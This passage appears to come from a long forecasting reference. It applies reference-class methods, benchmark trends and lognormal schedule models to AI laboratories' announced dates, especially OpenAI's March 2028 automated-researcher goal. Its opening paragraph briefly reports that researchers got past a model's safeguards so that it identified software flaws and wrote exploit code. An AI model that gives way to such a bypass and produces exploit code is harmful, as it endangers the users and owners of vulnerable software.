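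The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But whether or not Anthropic is right, the model was just as capable during the 19 days when nobody could use it. The answer to whether the public had access to a model this strong would have changed from yes to no and back within a month.

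Government review can also delay a release. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, for testing before a broad release. This will probably lengthen the gap between development and release for the most capable models, although officials could do some of their testing while the company does its own.

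In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. It said staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders, but OpenAI's statements about its mathematics model confirm that it had at least one such model that autumn. If laboratories start keeping their best models internal, a forecast of when an ability will be publicly released could resolve as "never" even though the ability has existed for years.

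### Two tests that models soon mastered

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles that come without rules or instructions, so the player has to work out what to do and apply it to new levels. Leading models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. By November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

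OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions the 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph. Both scores are real, but a forecasting question about when a model would reach 90 percent would have resolved in September on the adapted setup and still been open in November on GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score.

Progress was almost as fast on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Epoch revised the problems in between, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

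These rises look like proof that people underestimate AI. To test that, though, we need predictions that people wrote down beforehand.

### How forecasters did in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results for the 421 participants. The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than expected.

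| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
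| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

On the five tests, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. These forecasts were far more accurate than the companies' dates for cultured meat. But the five results are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, because a better model tends to raise all the scores at once.

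OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting figures for software and mathematics to 71.7 and 24 percent while the survey was open. Using the new figures makes the software forecast look more overoptimistic but barely changes the assessment of the mathematics forecast.

The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the survey gave an old figure for OpenAI. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion, but even a forecaster who knew that and expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, less than two-thirds of the actual figure.

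These forecasters were not typical. They came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A more skeptical group might well have guessed too low on more of the tests. But within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On each of the five tests, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, close to the expected 80 percent. On revenue, only 58 percent did. So for predictions of test scores a year ahead, forecasters have little reason to move the median in either direction, and no reason to make it later because weapons programs run late.

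### Biological Anchors

Forecasts that look decades ahead depend much more on each assumption. The best-known example is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who also came third in the AI Digest survey. Cotra wanted to estimate when AI would be able to match people across the board. The method had three steps:

- Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of a human brain.
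- Estimate how fast developers' *effective compute* would grow. This is the amount of computation they can use, multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it.
- Find the year when the supply reaches the requirement.

The resulting forecast centered on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this now looks about 20 years too late, and that most of the error came from the second step. Cotra and, later, Tom Davidson modeled effective compute as growing about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch measured the growth at 10.7-fold, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much computation and used it three times as efficiently as the year before.

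Small differences in yearly growth matter a great deal over a long period. Suppose that effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^12, roughly the distance the post has in mind. At constant growth, the time needed is:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

At 3.6-fold growth this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold growth about 12. Cotra's own model is more complicated, but the effect is similar. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

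Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate, about 1.3-fold, partly because researchers can make faster progress on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Later research found that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the gains, than on the hardest ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

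It is too early to call *Biological Anchors* wrong, because the 2030 date is also a forecast and people who expect current methods to fail still predict much later dates. But its range is already a problem. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many people now expect, partly because the model treated important growth rates as fixed numbers, ignoring their uncertainty.

Correcting Cotra's forecast based on weapons programs would have made it worse. Adding the usual third to the 33 years between 2020 and 2053 moves the date to 2064. That kind of correction is based on schedules from people who were planning their own projects and often needed someone to approve them. Cotra, however, was estimating other people's progress, and outsiders tend to overestimate how long others will take.

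### Why the surprises can mislead

A system can score well on tests without being ready for real work. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from tasks people do in their jobs. EconoTimes points out that this leaves open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of human-level AI, which is about economically valuable work. Epoch makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

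The fastest progress has been on problems whose answers are easy to check. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, argues that this is because developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers during training. If Karpathy is right, unexpected progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will soon make similar progress in strategy or other work whose answers are hard to check.

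Failures also get much less publicity. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and a week later it announced a solution to one of them. A user of a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumor that ten solutions OpenAI had announced earlier came from about 500 attempts. That would be a success rate of 2 percent, though a rumor is poor evidence for any exact figure. OpenAI's October results included statistics on the number of problems attempted, which should make such rates easier to check in future. The failure rate matters much more for a forecast about unsupervised work than for a forecast that a model will solve one famous problem.

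The revenue surprise is harder to dismiss as misleading. Customers spent almost twice as much as optimistic forecasters had predicted, so at least some of the progress in 2025 was useful outside the laboratory. But revenue is only a rough measure of ability, since a company can also increase it by selling the same product to more people.

### When to move a date later and when earlier

For a forecast about what a laboratory can do internally, an announced release date needs two corrections in opposite directions. The release will probably be late, but the model will probably work some time before the release:

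internal arrival = (planned time × schedule ratio) − release gap

Suppose the release gap is four months, which is within the range of the cases above, and the schedule ratio is 1.5, the median for the laboratories' promises. If a laboratory promises a release in 12 months, the forecaster should expect it in 18 and the model to work internally after 14, which is still two months later than the promised date. If the laboratory promises a release in four months, the forecaster should expect it in six, but the model should work internally after two. With these figures, the two corrections cancel out for a plan of eight months. The internal date is earlier than the announced date for shorter plans and later for longer ones.

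Subtracting a release gap makes sense only if the announced date is a release date. OpenAI's March 2028 goal is to have an automated researcher, whether or not it sells one, so there is no release gap to subtract.

| What the forecast is about | Starting point | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use a promised product | Announced release date | Later |
| Most intended users rely on it | Announced release date | Much later |
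| The developer has it working | Announced release date | Earlier for short plans, later for long ones |
| A model reaches a given test score within a year | Forecasters' median | Little or none |
| AI reaches a broad ability decades from now | A model of long-term trends | No automatic correction, but a wider range, including earlier dates |

Sometimes forecasters have no announced date to correct. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about four days after setting its agents to work on it, so even a forecaster who read every public announcement would have had no schedule to use. The best public evidence for such abilities is how fast models are improving on similar problems, since a lack of announcements is very weak evidence of how close a laboratory is.

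## Does reference-class forecasting correct the error, and which class fits AI?

The best-known way to correct an announced date is reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. It has made estimates more accurate in most tests, but nearly all of those tests used construction projects, and most were of cost estimates. For AI, the main difficulty is deciding which past projects are similar. OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028, but the middle estimate of when it will arrive ranges from March 2028 to 2034, depending on which reasonable reference class is used.

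### From a school curriculum to a method

Kahneman and Tversky proposed reference-class forecasting in the same report that described the planning fallacy. Kahneman had met the problem while helping to write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team members' guesses of how long the remaining work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Flyvbjerg recounts that the team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

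If the successful teams were spread evenly between seven and ten years, the median for all teams was nine and a half years, counting those that gave up as the slowest. The expert knew all this and still guessed much as everyone else did. This is only an anecdote, though, and its reference class came from one person's memory.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to ignore the project in front of them. They suggested moving an estimate toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted results before:

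corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is 0 if past estimates had no connection with results, and 1 if they predicted results perfectly. Suppose similar projects took 60 months on average and a team expects to take 24. If r is 0.25, the corrected estimate is 60 + 0.25 × (24 − 60), or 51 months. The forecaster should also widen the range around the estimate so that it is closer to the range of past results.

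Flyvbjerg turned the idea into three steps for planners of public works:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Collect the results and work out their distribution, such as the share of projects that overran by 10, 20 or 50 percent.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

In a longer version by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, planners first guess intuitively where their project falls in the distribution. This uses what they know about the project, but it can also reintroduce their optimism.

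### British railways, roads and software

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Planners add a percentage, called an uplift, to their estimate. The less risk of an overrun the decision-maker will accept, the larger the uplift. Flyvbjerg's figures for rail came from 46 past projects. An uplift of 40 percent left a 50 percent risk of going over budget, 57 percent left a 20 percent risk, and 68 percent left a 10 percent risk.

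Reviewers first used these official uplifts in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The reviewers applied the uplifts to the same basic cost and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. They thought even these totals might be low, because the uplifts were meant for projects about to win approval and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

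Those uplifts covered only cost. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), written by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects for the Department for Transport, added figures for delay, measured from final approval.

| Past projects | Number | Median overrun in time | 80 percent overran by no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% |
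| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| IT, all countries | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 51% | 140% |

The two IT rows imply very different schedules for a two-year British software project. On the international figures, the project has an even chance of finishing on time, and its manager should allow 38 months to be 80 percent sure. On the British figures, an even chance requires 36 months and 80 percent requires 58. The British sample may contain larger or more troubled projects, but a manager who looked at only one row would not see that the estimates differ.

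Among IT projects in all countries, 80 percent had overruns of no more than 70 percent measured from the first outline of the business case, and no more than 58 percent measured from final approval. The median overrun was zero at both stages. If AI projects behave the same way, a very early announcement is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates more than to move the median date later.

All these figures leave out projects that nobody finished, so a forecaster who uses them has to add the chance of "never" separately.

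### Does it make forecasts more accurate?

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives: Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a plan many times with random delays, and earned value management, which predicts the finish from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

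It is unclear how much evidence this test provides. According to the British update, it covered 56 construction projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes it as a test on a single construction project with four possible classes. These accounts could both be right if the 56 projects supplied the classes, but then the method beat the others on only one project. Either way, it did so only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one, so the choice of class mattered.

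In a larger test, reported in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which features make projects similar, then used those features to build classes from 52 real projects. On average, the method improved time forecasts by 4.3 percentage points and cost forecasts by 2.6. Matching projects on one feature improved time forecasts by 2.2 points, and matching on five improved them by 6.9. But when the correction also accounted for how widely past errors varied, time forecasts became 6.4 points worse on average. They suspect that this version overcorrected. The results were preliminary, and even the successful version improved forecasts only modestly.

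Other tests have covered only cost:

- A study of 420 Turkish public buildings used three-quarters of them as the class and forecast the rest. The method beat ordinary estimates and did best before the design was finished. After that, other statistical methods did better.
- Sydney's water company tried it on 11 projects, combined with a detailed analysis of risks. The average error was 3.5 percent under the estimate, compared with 5.2 percent over for 30 projects that used conventional methods. The detailed analysis may deserve much of the credit.
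- A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones. It did not improve the economic results overall.

The hydropower result illustrates a risk in correcting announced dates. A large correction protects against the many dates that are too early, but it makes the forecast wrong for the few that are right.

In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen followed one very large Danish project for years and concluded that reference-class forecasting had not improved its cost estimates. The people who applied the method still had interests of their own, even though it looks objective.

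Perhaps the most relevant test for AI is a study of 399 people forecasting political events. Those trained in probability were more accurate than those who weren't, and the advice to use comparison classes seems to have helped most. Such evidence is scarce outside engineering. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found no statistically validated research on the method for non-engineering projects.

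#### The dispute over the data

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction projects, reject much of the case for reference-class forecasting. They argue that complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error explain overruns better than planners' bias does, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic.

Part of the dispute is about which estimate to use as the baseline. Flyvbjerg compares final costs with the estimate at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui object that sponsors often change the design between that decision and the construction contract, so some of the apparent overrun is the cost of a different project. They prefer to measure from the contract, which makes overruns look much smaller. Eliasson's Swedish cost estimates rose far more before approval than after it, so the choice of baseline can make a large difference.

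Someone judging a builder should probably measure delay from the contract. Someone forecasting from a public announcement has only the announced date, so the reference class should measure delay from the first announcement, including delay caused by design changes. Whether past delays came from bias or complexity matters little for this forecast, as long as the new project faces the same causes.

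Two of the critics' other points are harder to answer. Sponsors who know that officials will add an uplift can start with a lower estimate, which cancels the correction. And a class of past projects can't account for trouble or help that no past project had.

### Four classes for an AI laboratory's goal

Nobody has built an automated AI researcher, so there is no reference class of completed ones. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) argues that reference-class forecasting does not apply to a nuclear plant whose design is radically different from earlier ones. But engineers estimating the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has built either, have proposed using other projects that were about as new and complex as the reference class.

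A Swedish official needed to know how far the cost of closing the country's nuclear plants might exceed the estimate, but almost no country had closed any on purpose. Consultants gave him a figure that implied less risk than building an ordinary road. He thought this made no sense, so he used past cost overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a minimum instead.

Four reference classes are obvious candidates for a goal like OpenAI's automated researcher. The entries below are rough judgments, except in the last row. The ratio for breakthrough products comes from the four driverless-taxi promises scored earlier, counting Ford's, which was never fulfilled, as the slowest.

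| | AI research goal | Weapons programs | Large software projects | Breakthrough products | Laboratories' past goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology at the start | Partly working | Often immature | Usually proven | Not yet working | Often nearly finished |
| Size of the step | Large | Medium to large | Usually small | Large | Usually small |
| Physical construction | Data centers | A great deal | Little | Cars or factories | Little |
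| Speed of feedback | Minutes to months | Months to years | Days to weeks | Days to years | Days to weeks |
| Who judges success | The laboratory | The sponsor, with auditors | The client | Customers and regulators | The laboratory or its customers |
| Middle schedule ratio | Unknown | 1.15 | 1.0, or 1.5 in the UK | About 3.7 | 1.5 |

Weapons programs are the best-documented reference class. Hundreds of them have written dates, the share that officials cancelled is known, and many began with technology that had worked only in a laboratory. But much of their delay comes from things an AI laboratory hardly faces, such as qualifying parts, building test aircraft and waiting for a flight range. Engineers may wait months to learn whether a change to a missile worked, while AI researchers can often find out the same day.

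**Large software projects** look closer to AI development because they involve the same kind of work, but most build something engineers already know is possible. A bank replacing its payment system may run late, but nobody doubts that one can be built. The record of such projects might therefore serve as a minimum for the expected delay, as roads did in Sweden. Anyone who expects an automated researcher to arrive closer to its date than a bank's new software would need a reason. This minimum is weak, though, because the median IT project in the international figures finished on time.

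**Breakthrough products** such as driverless taxis and cultured meat best match AI in the size of the technical advance required, since their makers also promised something that did not yet work. But this class is the most distorted by memory, because people remember the famous failures. Driverless taxis also had to be far more reliable than an automated researcher would need to be if someone checked its work.

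The remaining class is **the laboratories' own past goals**, which involve the same people, technology and motives. It would be the obvious choice if the goals were more numerous and more difficult. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for a proper class, and this one has 15, most of which were short-term promises to release a model the company was already building.

No reference class matches AI on every feature in the table. The laboratories' past goals are the closest match on every feature except maturity and the size of the step, which are probably the two that matter most for delay. Breakthrough products match on those two but on few others.

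### Choosing the class that suits the answer

OpenAI gave itself 29 months, until March 2028. The international software figure leaves that date unchanged, and the weapons figure moves it to about August 2028. The British software figure and the laboratories' own record both move it to June 2029, and the driverless-taxi figure moves it to 2034.

The answers differ because each class averages over different obstacles and the same delay produces a larger ratio on a short plan than on a long one. A forecaster who multiplies a 29-month plan by a ratio from nine-month plans assumes that delay grows in proportion to plan length, but there is little evidence about whether it does.

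The same reference class can give different forecasts depending on whether delay is measured in months or as a ratio of planned time. Apart from Siri, the laboratories' late products that were eventually released came within three months of their due dates. Adding three months to March 2028 gives June 2028, but multiplying the planned time by the laboratories' median ratio of actual to planned time gives June 2029.

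With this much freedom, people can choose a class that supports what they already believe. Participants in online debates about AI call this "reference class tennis". One side cites driverless cars, the other cites benchmarks that AI systems beat earlier than expected, and nobody changes their mind. The complaint is fair, but it applies even more to forecasts that use no reference class, because the same preferences influence them and are harder to see.

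Forecasters can limit their freedom in choosing a reference class by writing down which features make a past project similar before they look at how any of the projects turned out, much as Servranckx and colleagues asked managers about similarity first. They can also test whether two groups differ. In its update, Oxford Global Projects put bridges and tunnels into one class because it found no significant difference in their overruns. Such a test proves little with a small sample. The update also found no significant difference between the delays of British and foreign railways, but it had only eight British railways to compare.

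### "AI is different because it builds itself"

Some people reject every class on the list because AI systems, unlike tanks, can help develop their successors. They already write code and run experiments for the laboratories that make them. These critics argue that if AI progress speeds itself up, past delays in other fields can't be used to predict whether AI schedules will slip.

Researchers who study projects have heard many claims like this, and they use the term uniqueness bias for planners' tendency to see their projects as more unusual than they are. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) attributes it to people confusing what is new to them with what is new to the world. One manager at a logistics company rated a software installation in the Czech Republic as absolutely unique, although the company was already running the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

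That example comes from *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with the leaders of 219 finished IT projects. The leaders rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The analysis predicts extreme overruns, defined as 76 percent or more, for 37 percent of projects rated 10 and 1 percent of those rated 1.

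Among the 108 projects with schedule data, the study found that those whose leaders thought them unique were no later than the rest. The researchers asked leaders about uniqueness only after the projects had ended, which also weakens the cost result, because a leader whose project went badly wrong has a good reason to remember it as unlike any other. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues think the belief leads to overruns more than overruns lead to the belief, but accept that their data can't rule out the reverse.

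They also looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher, and found one for every project. This is good evidence that people claim uniqueness too easily. It has less bearing on AI, because 18 of the 23 highest-rated projects replaced old computer systems. Their test for uniqueness was also easy to fail, since a single earlier project with a similar scope was enough to rule it out.

AI's effect on its own development has some precedent, since engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. A project that is new in one respect also still belongs to some reference classes. When people called the Moon landing unique, NASA's leaders answered that hundreds of earlier spaceflights had supplied the basic knowledge and technology. An automated researcher will still need training runs, computing power, tests and safety reviews, all of which have track records.

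#### What evidence would justify an earlier date?

Flyvbjerg would let planners use a smaller correction only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the planners in the reference class did. Someone arguing for a smaller correction to an AI schedule would similarly have to show that the work will go faster than its planners expected, which is a stricter test than showing that AI speeds up research.

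Suppose AI makes 60 percent of a laboratory's work five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 5, or 52 percent, of the time it would otherwise need. If OpenAI set its 29-month plan without assuming this speedup, a forecaster who expected 43.5 months from the usual ratio of 1.5 should now expect about 23, and the automated researcher would arrive ahead of schedule. If OpenAI had already assumed the speedup, the forecaster should stay at 43.5.

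The second case is probably nearer the truth. OpenAI's plan put the research intern 18 months before the full automated researcher, so it presumably allowed for some speed-up. Only a larger speed-up than OpenAI expected would justify an earlier date, and outsiders don't know how much OpenAI expected.

The laboratories' record does not yet show that AI is making their dates easier to keep. They kept two of the seven scored promises they made in 2024 and two of seven in 2025. These samples are very small, and the table has no promises from 2026, when agents took over much more of the work. If the laboratories keep most of the dates they announced in 2026, there would be good reason to depart from the older record. A clear fall in the time between deciding to train a model and releasing it would also be a good reason. Counts of lines of code or hours of agent time would not be enough to justify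 the change.

### Several classes, with the weights in the open

Since no class fits well, it is safer to use several and publish the weight given to each. The laboratories kept 5 of 15 promises on time, international IT projects kept about half, and none of the four driverless-taxi promises was kept. A forecaster who weights these classes at 60, 30 and 10 percent gets a 35 percent chance that a promise is kept on time. One who weights them at 20, 20 and 60 percent gets about 17 percent. With the weights published, the two can see that they disagree about how much an automated researcher resembles a driverless taxi, and they can look for evidence on that.

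Forecasters can also count the most similar past projects in a class more heavily than the others. Early tests of this proposed weighting are encouraging, according to Cantarelli and colleagues. Weighting also helps because the more a class resembles the new project, the less a forecaster has to adjust the result by intuition, and optimism or pessimism usually returns through such adjustments.

Recent cases are better than old ones when the way people work has changed. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) left out every project that started before 1993, because the government changed how it estimated costs that year and its estimates became more accurate. Promises an AI laboratory made before it had useful coding agents may also need to be left out. Age alone is not a reason to drop a case, since weapons programs from the 1970s ran about as late as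 those from the 2000s.

A reference class of very recent promises can make laboratories look more punctual than they are, because only the promises with the shortest deadlines have come due. The class should therefore include promises that are still open.

Forecasts should also rely less on the reference class as the work goes on. The British update recommends relying on past projects at the start and on detailed estimates later, and it reports that combining the two works better than using either alone. In October 2025, there was little evidence besides how such promises usually turn out. By late 2027, how long OpenAI's agents can do research without correction should count for much more than how far behind schedule other companies' taxis were.

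## How can a forecaster turn an announced date into a probability?

A forecaster can turn an announced date into a probability by defining what counts as arrival, comparing the plan with past schedules, and then adjusting for elapsed time and other evidence. The method below is original to this reference, and several of its inputs are illustrative. For OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, it gives a chance of about 30 percent. Other defensible inputs give chances from about 10 to 43 percent.

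### Fix the event and the start date

OpenAI and the press have described the March 2028 goal in ways that call for quite different probabilities. In October 2025, Jakub Pachocki spoke of a fully automated researcher. The Information summarized the same goal as systems that can do "more advanced AI research" than an intern. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" by March 2028, alongside people. Any clear improvement on the research intern would satisfy The Information's version. The June version may be nearly true already, depending on what counts as a significant fraction.

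This example uses the stricter test suggested earlier. To pass, an OpenAI system must, by 31 March 2028, have done a month of research on a question it chose itself, without correction, and produced a result that outside experts judge worth publishing.

A forecast about what OpenAI will announce needs a separate calculation:

P(success announced) = P(test passed) + P(test not passed) × P(success announced anyway)

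If the chance of passing is 33 percent, and OpenAI would declare success in 30 percent of the cases where its system fell short, the chance of an announcement is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or 53 percent. Two people could agree completely about the technology and still give 33 and 53 percent because they are forecasting different events. (The formula assumes that OpenAI would announce any system that did pass.)

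The start date should be the first public announcement, 28 October 2025, which makes the plan 29 months long.

### Compare the plan with past schedules

The basic formula has two parts, the chance that the capability ever arrives and the speed of arrival if it does:

P(arrival by t) = (1 − c) × F(elapsed time ÷ planned time)

Here c is the chance that it never arrives. Among similar projects that did arrive, F is the share that did so within a given multiple of their planned time. F(1) is therefore the share that arrived on time, and F(2) is the share that took at most twice as long as planned.

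Someone with a full list of past schedule ratios can read F straight from it. For weapons programs, Dwyer gives a median ratio of 1.154 and a mean of 1.313, so the forecaster has to assume a shape for the rest. The lognormal distribution is a natural choice. It is a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, so it never goes below zero and has a long tail of very late projects. The median and the mean are enough to determine it:

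μ = ln(median) = ln(1.154) = 0.143

σ = √(2 × ln(mean ÷ median)) = √(2 × ln(1.313 ÷ 1.154)) = 0.51

The first number, μ, sets the middle of the distribution, and the second, σ, sets its spread. In most spreadsheets, LOGNORM.DIST(x, 0.143, 0.51, TRUE) gives F(x). The table shows the results for OpenAI's 29-month plan, first assuming that the automated researcher will eventually arrive, and then allowing a 15 percent chance that it never does.

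| Arrival by | Multiple of the plan | If it is certain to arrive | With c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 1.0 | 39% | 33% |
| August 2028 | 1.15 | 50% | 43% |
| June 2029 | 1.5 | 70% | 59% |
| August 2030 | 2.0 | 86% | 73% |
| Early 2031 | 2.2 | 90% | 77% |

Adding the chance of "never" also moves the median date from August 2028 to December 2028. The cumulative probability never rises above 85 percent, so no date can be given with 90 percent confidence.

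#### Choosing c

The weapons record suggests that c is about 20 percent. The example uses a lower figure, 15 percent, because a laboratory that drops one system usually builds another that does the same job, but this is a guess. Even a large disagreement about c changes the answer by only about ten points, since the chance of arrival on time is 37 percent if c is 5 percent and 27 percent if c is 30 percent.

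A temporary halt does not belong in c, because it delays a project without ending it. OpenAI's halts in 2026 may not even have caused much delay. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allotted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 percent the following week, but researchers shifted about 85 percent of the freed computing power to work on other models.

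A permanent stop belongs in c. Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. If governments created one and it blocked automated research altogether, the automated researcher might never arrive, however capable OpenAI's models were. A forecaster who thinks this is likely should raise c without changing F.

#### Changing the class

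The choice of reference class matters much more than c does. The next table gives the chance of arrival by March 2028 for several of the classes discussed earlier. For software projects, the British update gives a median and an 80th percentile, which also determine a lognormal curve.

| Reference class | On time, if it arrives | On time, allowing for "never" |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects, all countries | 50% | 43% |
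| Weapons programs | 39% | 33% |
| AI laboratories' promises | | 33% (5 of 15) |
| IT projects, UK only | 23% | 19% |
| Cultured meat on the market | | 11% (10 of 90) |

The two rows with blanks come from simple counts of promises, which already include products that never arrived. Multiplying them by 1 − c would count those failures twice. This mistake is easy to make because it is often unclear whether published records include abandoned projects.

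The weapons figure and the laboratories' own record are both 33 percent, but with only 15 promises, the match is partly luck. The cultured meat figure comes from a single industry, so it is more useful as a warning of how bad a record can get than as an estimate for OpenAI.

#### Changing the start date

F(1) is the same whatever the length of the plan, so the start date doesn't affect the initial chance of being on time, but it does affect the probability of finishing by any later date. OpenAI repeated the March 2028 goal on 6 September 2026. Counting from then would give a plan of about 19 months, and would move the median from August to late June 2028 and the 90 percent point from early 2031 to February 2030. Restarting the count would make the forecast look better, as rebaselining does.

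#### Why the fit is rough

Dwyer's tests rejected a normal distribution for the weapons data, but she did not test a lognormal one, and two summary numbers can't show whether a lognormal curve fits. The lognormal curve implies that 5 percent of programs finish in less than half their planned time, which is hard to believe for large weapons. The unfinished programs in the data had longer predicted cycle times than the finished ones took, so the data on the slowest programs depend most on guesses.

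Most of this has little effect on the estimate for March 2028, because the deadline is close to the middle of the curve. With the median kept at 1.154, lowering σ from 0.51 to 0.3 reduces F(1) from 39 to 32 percent, and raising σ to 0.8 increases F(1) to 43 percent. The same changes move the 90 percent point from early 2031 to December 2029 and August 2033, respectively. A forecaster can therefore use the curve for the announced date with some confidence, but its dates for very late arrival show little more than that such delays are possible.

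### Update as time passes

Each month without an arrival lowers the chance of meeting the deadline. Let s be the time that has passed and t the deadline, both as multiples of the plan. The chance of arriving between them is (1 − c) × (F(t) − F(s)). The chance of no arrival by s is 1 − (1 − c) × F(s). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of success given no arrival so far:

P(arrival by t, given none by s) = (1 − c) × (F(t) − F(s)) ÷ (1 − (1 − c) × F(s))

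In early December 2026, a little over 13 months into the plan, s is 0.46 and F(s) is about 0.034. The estimate is 0.85 × (0.389 − 0.034) ÷ (1 − 0.85 × 0.034), or 31 percent. If the researcher still hasn't arrived at later dates, and nothing else is known, the estimate changes as follows.

| No arrival by | Chance of arrival by March 2028 | Chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33% | 15% |
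| Early December 2026 | 31% | 15% |
| Late March 2027 | 27% | 16% |
| Late September 2027 | 17% | 19% |
| Late December 2027 | 9% | 20% |
| End of March 2028 | 0% | 22% |

The forecaster learns very little from waiting in the first year, because almost no project finishes that early. If the project misses its deadline, the same formula gives a 34 percent chance that it will finish within the following 12 months.

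The table assumes that outsiders would hear about an arrival quickly and that they have learned nothing else. The second assumption will be false by late 2027. If OpenAI's agents were then working for three weeks without correction, for example, 9 percent would be far too low.

#### A met interim goal

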